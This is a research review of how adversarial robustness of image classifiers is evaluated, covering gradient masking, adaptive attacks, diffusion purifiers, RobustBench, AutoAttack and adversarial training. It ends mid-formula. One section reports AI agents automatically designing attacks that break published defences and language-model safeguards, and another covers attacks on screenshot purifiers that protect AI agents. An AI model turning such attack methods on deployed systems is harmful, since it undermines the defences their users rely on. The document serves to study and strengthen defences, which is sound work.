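These cases came from a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed by the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

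Their main advice was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Researchers largely took this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model. They had selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences. But they made the selection before knowing the outcome, and nearly all thirteen had already passed an adaptive test.

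Designers often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how the two defences differed. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those that had failed, and used only known techniques. One defence kept the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input could alter which values were kept and change the scores abruptly. The designers intended this to destroy the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking functions that are hard to differentiate using only the network's outputs, which can succeed where gradients are useless.

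### A defence that drew convincing cats

A more recent defence, Ensemble everything everywhere, seemed to have better evidence behind it. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them from several layers of the network, and combines the results with a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. The paper reported high accuracy under AutoAttack. It also showed that an attack starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat" produced cat-like features, which looked like a sign of real robustness because adversarially trained networks often behave this way.

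In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence from its published code and strengthened the attack one piece at a time. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
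| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| As above, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| As above, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell most when the attack used a plain average in place of CrossMax to find the perturbation, then applied that perturbation to the real defence. An attack on a different network should not beat a direct attack on the target, so CrossMax must have been masking the gradient. The cat-like features were real, but networks that aren't robust can produce them too. AutoAttack cannot adjust to a new component like CrossMax, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists lower figures for some entries where an adaptive attack was more effective.

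### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. When used as a defence, or purifier, it adds random noise to the input to drown out any perturbation, then removes the noise before classification. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails against purifiers because they are random, their gradients vanish or explode over many steps, and computing the gradients exactly takes a lot of memory. Doubts about the high accuracies that designers reported date from 2023, when *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* criticised the usual tests and recommended a better procedure.

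Later estimates are much less favourable. *ADBM* (2024) computed gradients through the entire purification process, using many random draws and many steps, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure, a well-known purifier whose standard accuracy was 90.49%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also concludes that earlier tests overestimated the benefit. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack through a whole purifier reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. That test used only 64 images but still took two days on two data-centre GPUs. Few reviewers have the computing power to repeat it on a full data set, which helps to explain why the inflated figures lasted.

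Researchers disagree partly because they count successful attacks differently. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the defence's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each adversarial example only once, and reports that the defence collapses when the test corrects both faults. If a randomised defence gets an attacked image wrong 10% of the time, one trial will usually show a correct answer, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence erred in all ten trials, a much easier standard for the defence to meet. Researchers still have no agreed convention. The right one depends on the application, since a spammer can keep resending a message, while someone who alters a road sign may get only one chance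 with each passing car. A threat model for a randomised defence should therefore state how many tries the attacker has.

Kassis and colleagues also introduced an attack that makes smooth, broad changes to an image, which purifiers find hard to remove. In tests by *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than the size of the perturbation in an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm, so this result is not comparable with the 45.83%. Newer purifiers, including the one that *TARO* proposes, held up substantially better. However, the defence's own designers ran this test, on only 64 images, and many similar results have later failed to hold up.

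### When the attack code is wrong

Testers usually take their attacks from public software libraries, which contain errors. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image, it recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. No implementation scored 100%, which would have required always matching this best result.

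*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found some large differences between versions of the same attack. Its main example is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The weaker version restarted from five random points instead of one. Restarts normally strengthen an attack, but here they used up the allowance before the search reached small perturbations. On ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ norm, one version of APGD scored 97% and another, which used a different loss, scored 39.1%. A designer who happened to choose the weaker version would report a more robust network without being dishonest.

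Errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues ran their attack in several stages and applied the perturbation limit at each stage to the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations were ten times larger than the rules allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and checked them with a program that contained none of the attack code.

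### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can design such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that perturbs the images within the budget. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 cleanly written ones from a self-study course.

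In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises but only 30% of the published defences. All the agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the defences. An earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defences. Success on clean, simple code was therefore a poor predictor of success on real research code.

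The agents worked through the same stages as a human attacker, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. In one failure, it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the difficulty was thus ordinary software engineering. AI has improved greatly at this since the tests in 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

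In *Claudini* (2026), agents went beyond applying known methods and designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes that any new defence should at least survive such automated attacks. If that becomes normal practice, designers will no longer need expertise in attacks to test a defence seriously.

### Checks for a claimed defence

A reader can find many of these faults without running any code, some of them by simple logic. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that an attacker with less knowledge can, and a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the published results show an attack doing worse with more knowledge or a larger budget, that attack was too weak. In the paper on thermometer encoding, transferred adversarial examples reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should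 have been stronger, left it at 80%.

| Check | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|
| Do many small steps beat one large step? | The search gets stuck, or the gradient is misleading |
| Do white-box attacks beat transferred and output-only attacks? | Gradient masking |
| Does random sampling find no errors that the gradient attack missed? | Gradient masking |
| Does accuracy keep falling as the budget grows, and reach 0% with no limit? | Gradient masking or faulty attack code |
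| Does the result stay the same with more steps and restarts? | The search stopped too early |
| Does a loss based directly on the scores give the same result? | Vanishing probabilities or an inconsistent loss |
| Does the attack cover every part of the defence, with a good substitute for any step it cannot differentiate? | The attack solved a different problem |
| For a random defence, does the attack average over enough draws, and does the test allow repeated tries? | Noisy gradients, or a risk that one trial hides |
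| Does the attack find errors that the tester has planted? | The attack is too weak for this network |
| Did separate code check the saved images against the budget? | Perturbations that break the rules |
| Did someone design an attack for this defence in particular? | The defence has faced only attacks built for other defences |

A tester can check an attack by planting errors for it to find. The tester retrains only the network's last layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have a nearby image that gets a different answer. When Zhang and colleagues applied this check to the original test of Ensemble everything everywhere, the attack found such an image only 60% of the time.

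*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports two of these checks for defences that clean up screenshots before an AI agent reads them. On 20 shopping pages, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 percentage points and another's by 2.5, so the original attack on the first had stopped too early. The second check raised the attack's budget to 128/255 on ten pages, and the agent still made correct decisions 30% of the time with one purifier and 35% with the other. A budget that large lets an attacker turn any page a uniform grey. Unless the agent could do as well by guessing, the attack failed to find some errors that a stronger one would have found, and the purifiers' reported accuracy at smaller budgets may be too high.

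## What does the benchmark of Croce et al. measure, and how far can it be trusted?

An adaptive attack takes expert time and is designed for a single defence, so the results of such attacks can't be used to rank defences. RobustBench is somewhat less thorough, but it gives every network the same test. Its maintainers run a fixed set of attacks on each submitted model and publish the results on public leaderboards. They aim to show which ideas improve robustness and which only defeat the usual attacks. The benchmark started in 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses it as the reference.

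Croce and colleagues describe problems with earlier attempts to benchmark robustness. RobustML collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to test them with attacks, but too few did. DEEPSEC averaged a network's accuracy over many attacks, although a real attacker would use the most effective one. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences at the time.

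RobustBench has leaderboards for three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is the usual 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard, and separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. About half of the entries in the 2021 version of the paper were on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, which is the one people usually mean when they cite a RobustBench score. Entrants must have a public paper and share the trained network, and the maintainers then run the test. Anyone can download more than 80 of the networks.

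### Which networks can enter

Croce and colleagues accept only networks that a standard attack can test properly, which means three restrictions.

The benchmark accepts only networks with usable gradients, which rules out defences that round their inputs. Testing such a defence requires either an attack that uses only the network's outputs, which is usually weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for that defence. The benchmark loses little by excluding these defences, since Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied only on removing gradients.

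The network must also always give the same output for the same input. Randomised defences are hard to evaluate because averaging over random draws does not always defeat them, and researchers have no agreed way to count successful attacks against them. This rule has a bigger drawback, because randomness can improve robustness and some of the best-known certificates depend on adding random noise to the input. The rule also excludes diffusion purifiers in their usual random form.

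Finally, the benchmark excludes networks that run an optimisation procedure while they classify, as Defense-GAN does, because testers usually have to design a loss by hand for each such defence. This rule also excludes defences that adapt to each input at test time, which Croce and colleagues hoped to include later.

Croce et al. acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research on the excluded designs, and promise to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test. They chose dependable figures over openness to every defence. This seems the right choice for a leaderboard, because the reported accuracies of purifiers fell sharply once researchers computed the gradients properly. But a defence may be missing from RobustBench only because its design is excluded, so its absence is not evidence that it fails.

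### Four attacks in a row

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. It runs each attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

It begins with Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD that adjusts its step size. A poorly chosen fixed step can make a weak network look strong. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point it has found. This first run takes 100 steps and uses the cross-entropy loss.

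The next attack is APGD again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" are the network's raw scores. If z_y is the score of the right class and z₁, z₂, z₃ are the three highest scores in order, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃).

If the right class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5, so a designer cannot defeat this loss by inflating the scores, which would reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. The loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong, so raising it leads towards an error. AutoAttack uses a version that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeting particular classes lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

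The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Square Attack, which comes last, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is meant to catch networks whose gradients are hidden from the other three attacks.

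The table shows why AutoAttack needs this variety. It lists the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack alone and under all four together, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The figures come from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

| Designers of the network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
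|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

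Judged by cross-entropy alone, Pang and colleagues' network would seem the most robust of the five, but the DLR version of the attack breaks it on every image. In Atzmon and colleagues' network, nearly all the cross-entropy gradients were zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' network, while Square did better against it than any gradient attack. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks across all the deterministic networks tested. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

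Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of those 49 networks, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. Testing with AutoAttack instead of PGD can also change how defenses rank. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty forms of adversarial training, most of them designed to save computation. On CIFAR-10, a fast method called LIET scored 55.97% against 50 steps of PGD, while a slower standard method scored 54.17%. Against AutoAttack, the slower method was slightly ahead, with 50.49% to LIET's 49.99%.

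### The warning flag and the corrected entries

Xiao and colleagues' defence, which Tramèr and colleagues also attacked, keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a common sign of gradient masking. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

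AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, and RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy found with any attack, and ranks entries by that figure. On its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, later attacks have substantially lowered the accuracy of four entries.

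| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Network it was added to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 18.50% | 7.40% | none |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the leading network by about 1.5 points, enough to take first place. An attack that used a substitute gradient for the added operation lowered it to second, behind the original network. For Stable Neural ODE, the successful attack created adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the modified one. All three modified networks ended up scoring lower than the networks they were built on.

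The leaderboard flags the entries for Stable Neural ODE and for Xiao and colleagues, but neither MeanSparse entry. The flag detects only one symptom, an output-only attack that does better than it should, and a defence can mislead gradient attacks without being especially vulnerable to Square Attack. MeanSparse also shows that the restriction on gradients is not clear-cut, since its gradients were usable enough for the leaderboard but not accurate enough for AutoAttack.

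Scores for plain adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. Eleven of these networks were also tested by their own designers with a stronger combination of attacks, and the largest drop was 0.13 points, from 58.63% to 58.50%. An AutoAttack score is therefore more trustworthy for an ordinary network that differs only in its training. If the score depends on an added component, the network needs to be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on the score.

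### Reading a score

The leading entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Like every robust accuracy measured by attacks, this is an upper bound. It applies to one perturbation budget and one norm, and does not measure how quickly accuracy falls with larger perturbations.

The score also depends on which images are in the test set. For a score of 73.71% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.7371 × 0.2629/10,000), or 0.44 percentage points. On a fresh set of images from the same source, the same attacks would probably give between 72.8% and 74.6%. Randomness in the attacks matters far less. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 points.

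Comparisons between entries are somewhat more precise, because every network is tested on the same images and many images are easy or hard for all of them. If two networks get different results on one image in ten, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.32 points. The fourth and fifth entries, at 71.07% and 70.69%, could then easily swap ranks on new images, while the first entry's lead over the fourth is well beyond what chance would explain. Several older entries used a slightly smaller budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which makes their scores very slightly too high.

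Scores from smaller tests need more caution. The full test took almost 12 hours on one data-centre GPU for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, so researchers often cut it down. *Reducing information dependency* used 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested a quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The weaker attack or a slightly easier selection of images could explain a difference of that size. ImageNet scores use 5,000 images from a validation set of 50,000, and networks on that leaderboard may process images at different resolutions, so their attackers do not all search the same space.

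### What robust networks have in common

Croce and colleagues used their large collection of robust networks to look for side effects of robust training. They measured mostly CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness in the ℓ∞ norm.

Networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on images from other sources and on images with common corruptions. Networks that withstood more attacks on CIFAR-10 also withstood more on three variants of that data set. Whether robust networks lost standard accuracy depended on the threat model. Every network with high robustness at 8/255 was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network, but the best ℓ2 network had a robust accuracy of 82.32% and a standard accuracy of 95.74%, compared with 94.78% standard accuracy for the ordinary one.

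The robust networks' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4% for an ordinary network but 21% for the robust ones, and as high as 70% for one of them. Nearly all the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling the confidence with a single constant removed much of the gap. Some ℓ2 networks were better calibrated than the ordinary network even without this correction.

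Robust training for the ℓ∞ norm also made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as measured by whether their confidence dropped on images outside the CIFAR-10 classes, such as house numbers and textures. ℓ2 networks did about as well as ordinary ones, and one trained specifically for this purpose did better. The leaderboard score does not measure this ability, so anyone who plans to use low confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs should test it separately.

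Robustness varied considerably between classes, and ℓ∞ attacks affected the deer class most. The relative differences between classes generally shrank as overall robustness rose, although some training methods widened them. A network with 70% robust accuracy overall may still be much weaker on the class that matters to an attacker.

Earlier work had suggested that robust training makes networks leak more about their training data. Croce and colleagues tested this by trying to tell from a network's confidence whether an image was in its training set. Some robust networks leaked more than an ordinary one and some leaked less, and leakage was not strongly related to robust accuracy. It mostly followed the gap between accuracy on training and test images, so methods that reduce overfitting should also reduce leakage.

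Croce and colleagues report that adversarial examples made on robust networks worked well against other robust networks but poorly against ordinary ones, even though ordinary networks are much easier to attack directly. They also report that examples made on ordinary networks worked well against robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' test, where such examples lowered a robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 points. In either case, an attacker who has to make examples on a substitute network should choose one with the same kind of training as the target.

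### Can designers overfit to a fixed test?

A designer who knows which four attacks the benchmark uses can keep adjusting a defence until those attacks fail, even without intending to deceive anyone. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) criticises benchmarks for mostly applying attacks blindly, with no way to notice that an attack has failed for a known reason and fix it. It partly exempts AutoAttack's warnings and the flag on RobustBench from this criticism.

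The maintainers answer that AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complement each other, and they invite anyone to submit a stronger result. *Reliable evaluation* also proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences. The corrected entries show that this arrangement works when someone submits a stronger result. But it depends on volunteers, as RobustML did, and they have most reason to attack entries near the top. If the figures in the two columns match, the network may have withstood further attacks, or nobody may have tried any.

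### Is one budget enough?

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single budget can rank networks misleadingly. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool network A on five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255, and those that fool network B are 7, 7, 7, 30 and 30. At a budget of 8, A is still right on three images and B on two, but at a budget of 16, A is right on only one and B is still right on two.

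Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 robust networks at ten budgets to see how often rankings change with the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under the ℓ∞ norm all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these networks were trained for quite different norms, which makes reversals more likely than among close competitors. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only one pair changed order beyond the standard budget, and it was on ImageNet. The objection is therefore weaker for the most cited leaderboard.

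The alternative from Croce et al. uses attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation on each image, so one run gives the accuracy at every budget. An algorithm chose the combination of attacks using 17 of the networks, and the researchers tested it on the other 13. The combination has three versions, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, so a tester can reject a weak defence with little computation and use more on a promising one. They rank each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against budget, measured against an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real network for that image.

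The largest version matched or beat AutoAttack over whole curves on 12 of the 13 test networks under the ℓ2 norm and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the standard ℓ2 budget, it found robust accuracies that were 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack's. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average and never needed more than about 6,700 passes. The new method is therefore clearly better for some purposes, but it would not have lowered the best-known ℓ∞ scores by much.

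It also lacks an important safeguard, an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. It would have had no counterpart to the gradient-free Square Attack to use against Xiao and colleagues' network. Averaging over budgets also doesn't remove the need to choose which budgets matter, because it gives the same weight to perturbations that matter in an application and to ones too large to go unnoticed. Publishing the whole curve beside the usual score would keep the benefit of covering many budgets without requiring readers to accept a new average.

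### Are the images too small and the attacks too obvious?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple detector can spot them. They trained a detector on the frequency patterns in images. AutoAttack fooled their CIFAR-10 network every time, but the detector caught every altered image. It missed 43% of those from an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which makes smaller changes. Detection was also easier on larger images. On ImageNet pictures, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32×32 pixels and about 4% at 64×64.

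These results undermine the benchmark less than they may seem to. The networks were not trained for robustness, so much smaller perturbations would have fooled them, but AutoAttack does not minimize perturbations that are already within the budget. More importantly, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for perturbations that fool both it and the classifier. If half of the detector's test images were unaltered, its published scores also imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 8% of them.

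*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the objection about detection and adds a practical one. AutoAttack leaves nearly all ordinary networks with less than 10% accuracy, which makes it useless for comparing them, so the study used weaker attacks. That choice is reasonable for a study of ordinary networks, but the resulting scores measure how hard a network's errors are to find and provide little evidence about whether they exist.

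The concern about small images is better founded. Images of 32×32 pixels are convenient when training takes a lot of compute, but results on them may not extend to the images used in real products. The ImageNet leaderboards partly address this, but in the 2021 paper they had only six ℓ∞ entries, compared with 63 for CIFAR-10.

### Does a better score mean a better method?

Leaderboard entries differ in architecture, length of training and data as well as in the idea their paper proposes. Pan and Yao call this a crisis of comparability. In their own benchmark, every method trains the same small network on the same data. Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, a generic technique, made more difference there than most of the specialised ones. It raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. That six-point gain is as large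 as the gap between many leaderboard entries that claim to have advanced the field.

They also warn about synthetic data. Leading entries train on up to 300 million images from generative models, so many that some may closely resemble the test images. The scores would then overstate robustness on new images, and the 0.44-point margin does not include this error. RobustBench lists each entry's architecture and use of extra data, which helps readers compare similar entries but does not separate the causes of their robustness. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence about which finished network is most robust, but much weaker evidence about why.

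Croce and colleagues state that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations are a realistic threat where an attacker can submit a digital file directly, as with systems that block advertisements or detect copyrighted material. Physical attacks on cameras differ considerably from these, and even the corruption tests use artificial fog and blur. Croce and colleagues advise developers to work out what kinds of robustness their application needs before relying on any of the scores.

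## How robust are the best image classifiers, by test and by proof?

The best networks correctly classify about three-quarters of CIFAR-10's test images under every attack researchers have tried with perturbations of up to 8/255. Proofs of robustness cover fewer images, and most apply to smaller perturbations. The networks that do best under attack all use adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple form of it in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues combined it with PGD.

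### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

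where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve either exactly for a large network, so training alternates between approximations:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation to each, within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the network in its current state, usually for ten steps of 2/255, to raise the loss on each image.
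3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

The attack has to start again after each update because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. With a ten-step attack, each update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The factor is less than eleven, the total number of attack steps and updates, because an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, while an update also needs it for every weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, put the total training time at 3 to 30 times that of an ordinary network.

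Many recent networks use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss has one term for errors on the unaltered image and another for how much the perturbation changes the network's predicted probabilities. A constant β weights the second term, and a developer can raise it to trade some standard accuracy for robustness.

Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. Developers can stop training at the peak, but they have gained much more by training on more images.

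### From 44% to 74%

The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores of selected RobustBench leaderboard entries at a budget of 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width multiplier.

| Year | Main change | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
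| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images instead | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, still larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

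Most of these rows differ in several ways at once, but other pairs of entries help to separate the effects. The 2020 paper also reports a robust accuracy of 57.14% for its large network trained without extra photographs, almost nine points lower than with them. The 2021 paper reports results for three sizes of network trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

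The quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer image generator. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million of its images reached 67.31% robust accuracy, about four points more than the same design had reached with 100 million images from an older generator.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied only the share of synthetic images in training, which gives the clearest evidence for the effect of data. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another as a language model relates words. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the training images were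 synthetic, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

Weight averaging also contributed. Bartoldson and colleagues keep a second copy of the weights and, after each update, set it to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights. They test this averaged copy. Pan and Yao's comparison showed that this step, which takes little compute, can raise a small network's score by six points.

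In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the resemblance between synthetic and test images has inflated these scores. Pan and Yao also warn about this resemblance.

The 73.71% entry still led the leaderboard in April 2026, but it is no longer the highest published result. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, presented at a conference in 2025, has a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a standard accuracy of 95.76%. It needed very long training, as the same design reached only 72.17% robust accuracy after a fifth as many passes through the data. It has no added defensive component, so AutoAttack should measure its robustness fairly well.

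Many researchers now work on small networks, where the gains are more modest. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module that rescales a network's internal signals. On ResNet-18, a small network, the module raised accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Part of the PGD gain probably came from making PGD less effective, and an attack designed for the module might reduce the AutoAttack gain as well.

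### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would eventually solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A perfect generator would score 0, and the seven settings scored between 35.54 and 1.65.

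They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, it is

L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + F)^η,

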